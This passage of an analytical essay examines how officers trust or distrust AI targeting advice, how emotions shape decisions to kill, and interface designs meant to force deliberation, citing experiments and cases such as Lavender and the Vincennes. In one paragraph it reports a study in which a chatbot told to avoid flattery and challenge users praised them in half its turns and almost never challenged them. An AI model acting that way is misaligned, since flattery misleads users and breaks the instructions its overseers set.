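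The Israeli study doesn't fit this pattern. Its participants had little to check until they saw the sources, yet they held back. This may be because the system was proposing strikes, so anyone who distrusted it could decline and kill nobody. In the aircraft task neither answer was the cautious one, and in the Air Force dilemma people died whatever the cadet chose. If this is right, officers might be sceptical of a machine that recommends killing but readily believe one that recommends holding fire. That bias would benefit civilians, but an enemy might learn to exploit it. The experiment with aggressive and conservative AIs comes closest to testing this explanation, but its published summary reports only that both affected the hard decisions, not which had more effect.

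Neither high stakes nor warnings can be the whole explanation. Holbrook's participants were also deciding whether to kill, and they knew that the robot might be wrong, just as the Australians knew that their labels might be, but they still deferred to the robot. A warning seems to help people who have another way to find the answer, but it leaves others uneasy and no better informed.

In nearly all these experiments with a right answer, the machine was wrong about half the time. The Australian cadets noticed and stopped listening to it, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use a system that is right 80 percent of the time. People make the most automation errors with consistently accurate systems, and 80 percent is still far from that. No participant in these studies had seen 300 good recommendations in a row, so the studies probably understate how much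 an officer who had would defer.

People need enough time to check a machine's advice. In an experiment by Rieger and Manzey that Salatino and colleagues describe, people screened X-rays of luggage in either 4.5 or 9 seconds. They did worse with less time, with or without a decision aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's mistakes. Tatasciore and Loft had people choose unmanned vehicles for missions with automated advice, and people caught fewer of its errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. The time needed depends on the evidence being checked. Some of the Australian cadets complained that their 20-second clips were too long, because it takes only a moment to see what a man has in his hands. An analyst would hardly have time to open the file in the 20 seconds reported for each Lavender name.

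### From the survey to the war

The participants in these experiments were not in danger, and their decisions killed no one. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey with simulated scenarios. The replica was faithful, but the participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and they had no commander waiting for a list. Another of Schneier's readers asked how a strong aversion to algorithms could be consistent with the reports about Lavender. Both could be accurate. People may be wary of a machine when they consider a single proposal, yet still approve its output when their unit expects hundreds of decisions a day and their superiors have already vouched for the list. Kahn and colleagues also see a risk in procedures that demand too much trust, and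 they suggest studying that risk with teams in a laboratory.

Shereshevsky adds that destruction could grow even if soldiers weighed every recommendation properly. The law permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, and they have always left many alone, sometimes on moral grounds and sometimes because they had no time to find them. He contrasts a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that produces 50 in a day. Even if officers rejected half of these, they would attack far more targets than before. He notes that this is theory, and that a state determined to destroy might do so without such systems. If he is right, even a strong aversion to machine advice would protect civilians poorly when the list of targets is long enough.

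The experiments also leave out the mistake that may have mattered most at Minab, which is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. All of them tested how people respond to a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission. If some Central Command staff did rely on Maven to flag old records, they would have had to ask how old this one was without being prompted. Researchers could easily test this by giving officers a system that reliably flags outdated records for a week, then letting it miss one and seeing who notices.

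The crew of the USS *Vincennes* disregarded a correct machine reading under conditions that no survey can reproduce. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had a few minutes to identify it. The Aegis system's recordings, which the US Navy's inquiry examined, showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Sailors in the combat centre nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the captain fired.

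Kahn and colleagues write that the crew "rejected" the Aegis reading, which suggests that they considered it and decided against it. According to the inquiry, however, crew members misread it. One sailor had picked up a code associated with Iranian fighters, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, and after that the crew expected an attack. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare altitude figures on a small display during a gun battle. The sailors believed they were reporting what Aegis showed them, so it is not obvious that trusting it more would have helped, though a clearer display might have.

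Fifteen years later, the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado appears to have made the opposite mistake by believing a machine that was wrong. Both crews had minutes or less and acted on whatever suggested a threat, which was a stray code and a colleague's shout in 1988 and the machine's classification in 2003. The Australian cadets did something similar in a laboratory when they fired at a man with a camera in an area they knew to be hostile. In the worst moments, what soldiers already fear seeing may matter more than whether they trust their machines.

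## What do emotions contribute to a decision to kill, and can a machine help regulate them?

Fear makes people quicker to shoot and can make them worse at holding fire. *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* describes two experiments in which an opponent drew either a gun or a phone, and participants had to decide whether to shoot. Under the threat of an electric shock, they shot armed opponents faster and more accurately. In the second and larger experiment, they also shot more opponents who had drawn a phone. The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery believed they faced a much greater threat than the participants did.

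The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued, partly for this reason, for weapons that feel neither fear nor anger. A less drastic response is emotional regulation, which means influencing which emotions a person has, how strong they are and how they affect that person's actions. Soldiers have always done this for themselves and for each other. Some researchers now want decision-support software to help, but whether that is wise depends on what emotions contribute to a decision.

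### Anger and abuse in Iraq

In late summer and autumn 2006, a US Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq about their mental health and, for the first time, their treatment of civilians. About 10 percent admitted mistreating non-combatants (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). Mistreatment meant stealing from them, needlessly damaging their property, or needlessly hitting or kicking them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. More than a third of each group would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would have reported a team member for unethical behaviour.

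Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that anger was a normal reaction to seeing friends killed, and that good leadership had kept troops from acting on such thoughts. But one in ten troops said they had mistreated civilians, which is hard to reconcile with her claim about leadership.

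The survey doesn't prove that anger caused the abuse, because the angriest soldiers may also have seen the most fighting. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, later tried to separate such causes in a sample of 421 soldiers from one brigade in Iraq. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder had about four times the odds of having damaged property or hit someone needlessly, but this association disappeared once the researchers accounted for combat experience and other differences. Combat remained a clear predictor, and each additional exposure, such as an ambush or a nearby explosion, raised the odds by about 7 percent. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base averaged 19 exposures on the researchers' scale, compared with 8 for the others, a gap that corresponds to roughly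 double the odds. The analysis can't rule out a separate effect of anger, because it didn't include anger and only 28 soldiers in the sample had committed the abuses.

Laboratory results on anger are mixed. In *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, people whom the researchers had made angry identified weapons about as accurately as people in a neutral mood, and they took longer to judge harmless objects, apparently to avoid mistakes. *Subjective affective experience under threat is shaped by environmental affordances* reports that people imagining a threat felt angrier when they had a weapon, but only if they chose to fight. Deciding to attack may therefore produce some of the anger that seems to explain the attack. Neither experiment comes close to the experience of losing a friend. Warner and colleagues point out that some veterans have described rage they could hardly control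 after such a loss.

The survey also concerned troops who met civilians on the street. A staff officer at a screen has fewer opportunities to physically abuse anyone, and boredom may be a more common problem for her than rage. But anger could still affect what she approves, if the reported link between a desire for revenge and approvals in the Israeli experiments is real.

### Feelings that hold people back

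Other emotions can stop people from doing wrong. Paul Scharre's sniper team never considered shooting the girl with the goats. In *Choice processes and their consequences in morally conflicting military decisions*, Krosch, Figner and Weber (2011) studied how people decide when military and humanitarian duties conflict. People who decided analytically tended to make the military choice, while those who relied on their feelings tended to make the humanitarian one. When two ways of deciding favored opposite choices, people found it harder to decide and worried more afterwards.

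This suggests that an officer whose emotions are dulled may lean towards the mission without noticing, though the humanitarian choice is not always right. In *Moral & Ethical Decision Making in Canadian Forces Operations*, fifteen senior Canadian officers interviewed by the consultancy Humansystems described ethical decisions in which reason, emotion and intuition often worked together. Drawing on the British Army's experience in Afghanistan, Redgwell (2023) similarly argues in *Virtuous Leadership in Combat* that virtues such as compassion and prudence make leaders less likely to behave unethically, even under great stress.

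Disgust at the sight of a burned child can help a soldier recognise that something terrible has happened. But *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking* (Messervey, Peach and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which disgust made people behave less ethically, and it identifies strong emotions throughout the official reports on abuses by British soldiers in Iraq and Canadian soldiers in Somalia. Disgust at a wound and disgust at a prisoner may feel much the same but have opposite effects on how a soldier treats people. Sorting emotions into good and bad will therefore not help a designer much, because their effect depends on what they are about.

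### Who in the chain needs to feel something?

In *Role of emotions in responsible military AI* (2023), van Diggelen, Metcalfe and colleagues argue that everyone in the decision chain needs an appropriate level of emotional involvement, because emotions "intrinsically reflect the human's personal values towards the decision-making problem" (quoted by Joanna Wilson). If an officer feels dread on reading a strike proposal, the dread shows that the plan threatens something she cares about, possibly before she can say what it is. An officer who feels nothing doesn't get that warning and has to rely on those the software's designers thought to include.

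Van Diggelen and colleagues defend "appropriate" emotional involvement, which implies that involvement can be too strong as well as too weak. They leave open the hardest question, how much dread is the right amount, and nobody has a measure of that.

The claim is also demanding because it asks everyone, not just the commander who approves the strike, to feel its weight. By the time a target reaches her, colleagues have turned a place into a number, a label and a recommended weapon, and the file may contain little else for her to respond to. The staff who entered the Minab site into Maven were working from an outdated label, so they could only have responded emotionally to that label. If the claim is right, it therefore matters most early in the chain, when someone can still find out that the building is a school.

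An analyst who responded with full emotion to each of several hundred targets a day would probably not last long in the job, and she might protect herself by going numb. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that designers build emotional support into military AI. This support would have to calm people who are overwhelmed by stress, and draw attention back to the victims when distance and routine have made people indifferent. At 300 targets a day, the second task may be impossible without cutting the number of targets.

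### Does the law of war depend on emotion?

Lawyers tend to imagine the ideal commander as a reasoner who applies the rules without emotion. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions*, thinks this picture helps supporters of autonomous weapons, because a machine fits it better than any person could. Their opponents then have to rely on ethics rather than law to argue for keeping people involved. Greipl wants to make that argument from within the law.

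Greipl starts from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's patients, who became worse at reasoning and making decisions after brain damage reduced their ability to feel emotion. She concludes that people need emotion to choose between competing values. International humanitarian law constantly requires such choices, most clearly in judgements of proportionality. If applying the law takes emotion, a system without emotion cannot simply replace a person who applies it. On this view, governments should spend less effort on technical means of controlling machines and more on deciding which judgements to delegate at all. Greipl would put strict limits on AI in legal assessments, but she welcomes systems that help people regulate their emotions.

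The argument is convincing about how people apply the law, but less so about what the law demands. Damasio's patients show that people who lose emotion decide badly, but not how much emotion is best or whether a machine with a different design would fail in the same way. A court that reviews a strike looks at what the commander knew and whether a reasonable commander could have judged the harm acceptable. A commander who verified the target and chose the smaller bomb would have broken no rule, even if they felt no emotion.

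Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, argues more from responsibility than from neuroscience. Wilson is a law lecturer at the University of the West of Scotland, and her essay appeared on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog. She holds that respect for the dead requires at least that somebody can accept responsibility for the decision to kill and give the reasons for it. She adds that empathy and caution restrain violence when the legal principles are hard to apply. She concludes that AI should remain a tool that extends people's agency.

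Wilson acknowledges that emotions lead to revenge killings, disobedience and cruelty, and that some people hope machines would make war more humane by removing emotion. She replies that AI is arguably no more predictable than people, since nobody can fully explain how such systems reach their outputs. This argument is weaker than her point about inhibition, because a system can be impossible to explain and still make fewer mistakes, and testers can count mistakes. On inhibition, she quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks combatants should always feel deep inhibitions about attacking non-combatants. An inhibition can work in a case that no rule-writer or programmer foresaw, as it did for Scharre's team, but it has no effect on an officer who doesn't know that the people in the building are non-combatants.

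Wilson thinks that military decisions ought to be difficult. Anyone who wants to build software that makes them emotionally easier has to answer her.

### How support might work, step by step

Suppose an officer is in the eleventh hour of her shift at a targeting desk, and a rocket killed two people from her unit that morning. Her software ranks and displays targets. What might it do about her state of mind?

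The software would first have to detect the officer's emotion. A camera could record her face and where she looks, a microphone could record her voice, and a wristband could record her pulse and how much her skin sweats. The software could also use data it already has, such as how quickly she clicks and whether she opens the newest photograph. The theologian Max Tretter (2024), in *Equipping AI-decision-support-systems with emotional capabilities*, proposes comparing such readings with a benchmark, because some stress is normal in a war. The benchmark could be the emotion people typically show in that kind of situation, or the emotion this officer typically shows. He would prefer thresholds that fit both the person and the situation, and regards averages as a stopgap.

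If her readings were well outside the normal range, the software could warn her that people in her state make more mistakes. It could slow her down, for example by delaying a strike for ten minutes unless troops were in immediate danger, or recommend that she stop until she is calmer. It could also suggest that a colleague take over temporarily. Tretter describes the warning, the pause and the handover. He also stresses that emotion is useful, since worry can make people think more carefully, and a system could in principle detect that someone is too emotionally detached.

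Software might make an indifferent officer more aware of the people the screen hides from her. It could show who is likely to be in the building at that hour, open a street-level photograph next to the satellite image, or tell her a month later who died. The Ukrainian pilots who spared Ruslan Anitin could watch him plead, but an officer whose file lists only "structure, two storeys" cannot see the people who might be inside.

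| Step | What evidence exists | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Detect strain | Physiological stress and gaze go with performance in shooting drills | Detecting a harmful state in someone at a targeting desk |
| Warn | Naming an emotion changes distress, sometimes for the worse | Warnings that improve decisions about strikes |
| Slow down | People catch more of a machine's errors when they have more time | A pause that starts when a sensor detects emotion |
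| Hand over | None specific to emotion | The whole step |
| Restore human detail | Single cases such as Anitin's | Displays that reliably make officers more careful |

Greipl says that research on using AI for emotional regulation is ongoing and faces technical challenges. Most of what such systems would do in a decision to kill still belongs in the right-hand column. The evidence for the first row comes largely from police officers and others in armed encounters.

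### What sensors can and cannot tell

Some physical signs of stress are associated with worse performance. *Perception during use of force* found that people who showed more physical signs of stress during a stressful combat drill were also less aware of their surroundings. But everyone in the drill had to use force, so the drill could not test who would shoot the wrong person. In a separate exercise before the training, six of the 24 participants fired on an unarmed person who was behaving aggressively, and two fired on an unarmed person who was passive.

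A designer may learn more from where people look than from how they feel. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, finds that officers who decide correctly whether to shoot direct their attention efficiently. In one of the studies, when elite officers correctly shot an armed suspect, the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand rose from 18 to 71 percent. The equivalent at a targeting desk would be to record whether the officer opened the latest image and how long she spent on it, which doesn't require guessing her emotions or pointing a camera at her face.

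Guessing emotions is much harder. Tretter reports that current systems recognise them accurately in white, middle-aged Western men and less accurately in people of other ages, races, cultures and genders. In a mixed unit, such a system would therefore give false warnings about some members and miss problems in others. Measuring arousal avoids some of this problem but reveals little about what caused it. An officer's pulse may race because she wants revenge or because she has just realised the building is a clinic. Krosch and colleagues found that people whose skin showed more arousal while deciding also expected to worry more about the choice afterwards. So arousal can accompany a conflict of conscience, and a system that treated it as impairment might interrupt an officer when she was taking the decision most seriously.

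Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose officers are in a harmful state for 50 of every 1,000 decisions, and a system detects 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It would raise 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 70 percent of its warnings would be mistaken. These figures are invented, but any detector has this problem when the state it looks for is uncommon. Officers would soon learn to dismiss the warnings, including the one on the evening after the rocket attack.

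The survey results suggest a simpler approach. If combat exposure predicts misconduct better than a psychiatric symptom does, commanders can identify many of the units at risk from patrol logs and casualty reports. They know which cell lost two people that morning, and can relieve it without monitoring anyone's heart rate.

### Training people before they need it

Armed forces can also teach emotional regulation in advance. Messervey and colleagues, who work for Canada's Department of National Defence, think that ethics training neglects the effects of stress and emotion. Most of it takes place in classrooms, where calm people reason about principles and case studies. On operations, stress pushes people towards automatic reactions, and anger and disgust make unethical behaviour more likely. Soldiers were dissatisfied with slide presentations, and *Compromised Conscience* cites the Iraq survey,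 in which more than 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of Marines had faced ethical situations where they did not know how to respond.

Messervey and colleagues recommend adding three exercises to realistic training before deployment. In affect labelling, a soldier names what he is feeling. In goal-setting, he decides beforehand how he intends to act. In perspective-taking, he imagines the situation as another person experiences it. Practising these exercises under stress is meant to help soldiers use them under stress later. The researchers describe how to test the programme but do not report a test. They also note that only one earlier study had measured the effects of ethics training under combat conditions.

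In that study, Warner and colleagues examined training that an American division in Iraq gave all its soldiers in the winter of 2007–08. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and was built around clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Commanders taught their immediate subordinates, who then taught their own. The discussion covered how to cope with stress after a fight, how to use no more force than necessary, and early warning signs such as cursing at civilians or killing animals. The researchers compared anonymous answers from one brigade before the training and about three months after it.

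| Soldiers who said that they... | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had damaged or destroyed private property needlessly | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant needlessly | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| had met ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
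| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All of these changes except the fall in hitting and kicking were too large to be likely by chance. The soldiers in the second sample had also seen more combat, which would normally predict worse conduct. But the study had no control group, and the soldiers had just heard from their commanders what was expected of them, so they knew which answers sounded right, even on an anonymous form. The training also covered much more than managing emotions. Warner and colleagues credit the discussions with leaders, which changed what units expected of their members, and think the choice of film clips mattered little. If they are right, a machine could not easily reproduce the part of the training that worked.

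More laboratory evidence supports affect labelling, but the findings conflict. In *Affect labeling*, Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory (2022) showed people upsetting pictures and had them choose the word that best fitted their feelings. In the first experiment, with 63 participants, labelling reduced distress whether people did it immediately or ten seconds later. In the second, with 79, it reduced distress over very disturbing pictures but increased it over mildly unpleasant ones. A prompt asking an officer to name her feelings might therefore help after a rocket attack but make an ordinary shift more unpleasant.

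In *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*, Ariely, Mokady and colleagues (2026) showed people unpleasant pictures in two experiments, with 111 and 115 participants. Some people just looked, some typed the name of their emotion, some practised reappraisal by inventing a story about the picture that made them feel better, and some named their emotion and then reappraised. On a seven-point scale, reappraisal alone reduced unpleasant feelings by 1.3 points in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second, but the benefit disappeared when people named their emotion first. People who only named their emotion felt slightly worse than they had at the start, though not reliably worse than people who just looked. One or two days later, none of the techniques had a detectable effect.

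The people who did both had only 12 seconds, so they may not have had time to invent a good story. Ariely and colleagues also suspect that typing a word fixes a feeling in the mind more firmly than saying it aloud. Soldiers in training could speak, and could practise for weeks. The experiments still give a designer little reason to add an on-screen prompt for officers to report their feelings. Ariely and colleagues cite other research in which people who reappraised with a peer's help still felt better 24 hours later, which again favours a colleague over a prompt.

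All these experiments measured how bad people felt, not how they treated anyone. This matters especially for reappraisal. An officer who tells herself that the family has probably left the house will feel better about the strike, and she will have followed the reappraisal instructions exactly. But if the family is still there, she has also suppressed the doubt that might have made her check.

Canada's defence research agency is trying to make training more like real operations. In one project, military personnel face moral dilemmas in virtual reality while researchers record their heart rate variability and ask about feelings such as shame and guilt (DRDC, 2025). The researchers compare their responses with those of people who read the same scenario on paper. They hope this training might eventually reduce moral injury, the lasting psychological harm that can follow from doing or witnessing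 something that violates one's moral beliefs. The scenarios could traumatise people, so the team has begun to explore software that would adjust the experience to each user in real time. This may be the most sensible first use for emotion detection, because a mistaken reading would spoil a training session rather than kill someone.

Realistic training does not automatically teach restraint, however. In *A Reasonable Officer*, about 28 percent of the police officers in a lifelike scenario shot someone they should not have shot. The odds of wrongly shooting a suicidal person who was holding a knife rose by 37 percent with each higher level of training and by 12 percent with each year of service. The more highly trained officers may have differed from the rest in other ways, or their training may have taught them to shoot people who are holding knives.

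### Surveillance

An armed force that used emotion detection in a targeting cell would continuously monitor the faces, voices or bodies of its own people. An officer's commander might use the data to decide on her promotion, and a prosecutor might ask for it after a strike that killed civilians. Soldiers who knew this would learn to hide their feelings or ask for postings without monitoring.

In the Iraq research, soldiers admitted to hitting civilians and damaging homes. Warner and colleagues collected no personal information, sealed the forms in envelopes and kept them in a locked box that only the researchers could open. A system that warns a particular officer at a particular moment cannot offer her that anonymity. It could keep the readings on her own device, show the warnings only to her and delete everything at the end of the shift. But then nobody else would know to order her to stop,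 and an investigator could not find out whether she had ignored a warning.

### Tretter's "yes, but", and the risk of dulling reluctance

Tretter conditionally supports giving decision-support systems emotional capabilities. He thinks it would be negligent to reject the systems, because strong emotion can lead to hasty decisions that get people killed. But he wants a broad public debate, open to all perspectives, about where and how to use them, and precautions from the start against the loss of human agency, responsibility and trust. Unless both conditions are met, he opposes such systems.

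Tretter worries that a system that reads emotions could reduce an officer's agency by making it harder for her to disagree with it. People already find it hard to contradict a recommendation when they may have to justify themselves afterwards, and a gut feeling or past experience may not count as a justification. If the system also reads emotions, colleagues can put any disagreement down to the officer's state of mind. When she objects that the photograph looks wrong, for example, they can point to a record that she was upset. Tretter adds that a system that knows a user's mood could steer her towards a particular choice far more precisely than one that doesn't.

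These conditions are reasonable but hard to apply to armed forces. Militaries classify much of what their targeting systems do, so the public would be debating something it cannot inspect. Tretter also gives no test for deciding when the precautions are good enough, and an organisation that has already bought the system will be inclined to think they are. Greipl is more hopeful and expects that non-invasive systems could help commanders comply with the law and protect civilians better. Wilson does not discuss emotion detection, but her view that killing should stay difficult implies the objection that people who want fewer delays will be tempted to treat reluctance as a fault.

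The benchmarks make this objection more serious. If the software compares an officer with what is typical in her situation, it treats the unit's usual feelings as the standard. In 2006 most of the Marines who answered the survey did not agree that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, so a Marine horrified by an insult to an Iraqi family might have registered as abnormal. If the software instead compares an officer with her own past, someone who has gone numb over six months of approvals would look normal every day, because her benchmark would have shifted with her.

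Handing a distressed officer's decisions to a colleague could do the most damage. Suppose an officer reviewing a strike on a house is visibly distressed, and the software suggests that she pass the decision to a calm colleague, who approves it. If this happens often, the armed force ends up sending its hardest cases to the people least troubled by them, without anyone intending it. The colleague also lacks the background to the case, as Bainbridge's operators did when an alarm called them in.

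Designers could reduce this risk by making the system one-sided. It could delay an approval but never question a refusal, and it could ask for a second opinion without replacing the officer who had doubts. That would suit planned strikes on buildings, where waiting a day usually does the attacker little harm. It would work badly for air defence, because an operator frozen by fear may let a missile through to a crowded base or city. A rule for emotional support would therefore have to name the kind of decision it covers.

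## Can a system make people deliberate instead of merely approve?

Delaying an approval by ten minutes helps only if the officer spends that time thinking about the strike. Many decision-support screens give her little to consider beyond a single recommendation, which she accepts or rejects. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) criticises this arrangement for leaving people no way to agree with part of a recommendation. On such a screen, an officer who agrees with the target but thinks the bomb is too large must approve both or reject both.

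Researchers have proposed other screens that make people do some of the reasoning themselves. They have tested most of these on civilians doing harmless tasks, so the results are better evidence of how people treat advice than of how officers would judge a target.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick, habitual judgement and pushes the person to reason. Doctors already use some, such as checklists or a requirement to rule out one alternative diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the technique on people receiving advice from an AI. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others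 had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds, or saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. Those who saw its suggestion immediately found it 8 percent of the time, and those who used one of the three forcing designs found it 27 percent of the time. Forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all the questions, forcing made no difference to the score, which suggests that people also made less use of the AI's good advice.

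Answering first did not reliably beat waiting or clicking a button. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that interrupting people helps than that committing to an answer does. Su, Rimell and colleagues tested the effect of committing more directly in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week. In one group, the chatbot offered only coaching until people had written down a position and an argument for it, and then it could draft text. Another group got the drafting feature after the same delay, whatever they had written. Everyone then checked AI-written passages for errors without help.

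The people who had to contribute first found about as many errors as those who had waited, but they finished the check faster and were better at classifying what was wrong. Their whole session took no longer. Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later and separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Unlike with the meals, hiding the recommendation on a targeting screen doesn't conceal it, since the building is in the officer's queue because the software nominated it. To make her first judgement a real one, designers would have to mix in sites that nobody nominated, including known schools and clinics, and make sure that no approval of those could reach a weapon. These sites would also allow quick feedback on her answers, which targeting rarely provides.

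### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

An explanation attached to a recommendation usually gives reasons to accept it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed dropping the recommendation. In his design, called evaluative AI, the software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The user then picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. If the question is what a building is used for, the hypotheses might be "barracks", "school on former military land" and "empty".

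The early tests had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had people sort houses by price. Those who saw evidence without a recommendation were more accurate and relied less on the software, although they also ignored it slightly more often when it was right. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate whether someone earned more than the median, and found no improvement. A system that leaves users in control also lets them skip the evidence. Le's participants saw some evidence by default, while Kornowicz's had to click for it and engaged with it only superficially.

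In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied how much evidence people demand before they say yes. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some got an AI's recommendation with or without extras, and some could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The AI was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

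The study's measure comes from signal detection theory, which scores separately how well a person tells real cases from false ones and how readily she says yes. If H is the share of real themes she accepts and F the share of false ones, her criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. A lower c means she needs less evidence to say yes. Compared with the c of people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. It was still 0.21 lower when people could explore alternatives alongside a recommendation. When they could explore alternatives without a recommendation, the difference was small enough to be chance.

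To see what 0.34 could mean, suppose that an analyst working alone accepts 70 of 100 real military sites and wrongly accepts 5 of 100 civilian ones. If her criterion fell by that much and her ability to tell the two apart stayed the same, she would accept about 81 of the military sites and about 10 of the civilian ones. Her unit would see her finding more targets and might well conclude that the software had improved her work.

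Participants who knew more about such puzzles solved them better, but their threshold did not depend on their knowledge. None was a professional analyst, so the result only raises the possibility that the same is true of experts. It also suggests a more troubling interpretation of the Israeli experiment in which explanations removed officers' reluctance to approve a machine's targets. The protection slowed people down. Those given evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given only an answer.

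### Questions and machine opponents

A reflection machine gives the user questions instead of suggestions. Its inventors intended it for doctors, who would have to explain why they accepted or rejected a recommended treatment. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI phrased its explanations as questions.

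The choice of prompt affects how much people rely on an AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not add to mental effort. Doing both was no better and possibly worse. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, however, so an armed force that chose its prompts by surveying officers might choose the wrong one. At Minab, the assumption that needed questioning was that the label was still current.

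Software that holds a conversation could notice a thin answer and ask again, but it may not challenge people even when told to. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined a trial in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either with a chatbot or by answering nearly the same questions on a written form. In the larger of its two studies, the chatbot's users ended slightly more doubtful and less committed. The researchers coded all 17,930 turns of the conversations and found that the chatbot kept to its limit on reply length. It was also told to avoid flattery and to challenge people gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them.

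The written form asked for each decision once. The chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and those it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. The researchers could not assign the pressure at random, so the chatbot may have pressed these people more because they were already hesitant. Doubt is not always a bad outcome when the decision is whether to bomb a house, but it should come from the evidence and not from repeated questioning. The finding about instructions is more worrying for anyone buying such a system, because a contractor can truthfully state that the software is instructed to challenge the officer, and only the transcripts will show whether it ever does.

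A machine devil's advocate argues against whatever the user or group is about to do. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), it helped junior members of a group feel less alone in their dissent. One said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Others doubted that its subtle effect on decisions was worth the effort. The review *Who Does What?* (2026) reports research in which such a machine did little to improve a group's use of AI advice when it argued against the majority's view. People also treated it as a person, which may have made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss.

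The effect on juniors is the promising part, since a junior is often the one who notices that a wall has moved. But a machine that objects to every strike gives a commander no reason to stop for any particular one. Its objections would have to be stronger when the evidence is weaker, which requires the software to judge each case well. Armed forces already have human red teams to raise objections. A machine could do this for all 300 targets in a day, but a commander could ignore it without having to face a person.

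### Competing values side by side

Software could also list the options in rows and the things at stake in columns, without adding them up. This suits proportionality, where a single score would hide the weighing the officer is supposed to do. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) goes further by proposing that the person be an essential part of how the system examines its own reasoning. It draws on reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together.

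Suppose an officer accepted five expected civilian deaths last week to destroy a mortar, and today refuses to accept two to destroy a radar. The software could show her the two cases side by side and prompt her to explain the difference. She may have a good explanation, or she may realise that she was wrong last week.

This mechanism has the least evidence. The closest test is the study of US cadets, many of whom switched when an adviser stressed a different value, so showing both values at once might at least keep people from favouring whichever they heard last. Whoever chooses the columns still has a lot of influence. A display will probably have a column for delay, because delay is easy to measure, but none for the cumulative effect of repeated strikes on a district.

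### Johnson's framework, REASON and the design of control

James Johnson, who studies AI and strategy at the University of Aberdeen, wants to build structured moral reasoning into decision support for crises. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (Johnson, 2026) combines three schools of ethics. Duties set limits, estimates of consequences inform the choice within those limits, and people of good judgement serve as models of virtue. An officer might see whether an option breaks a rule, what it would probably cause, and how a respected commander handled a similar case. Johnson also wants mandatory ways to override the system, mechanisms that calibrate trust, and context-specific training.

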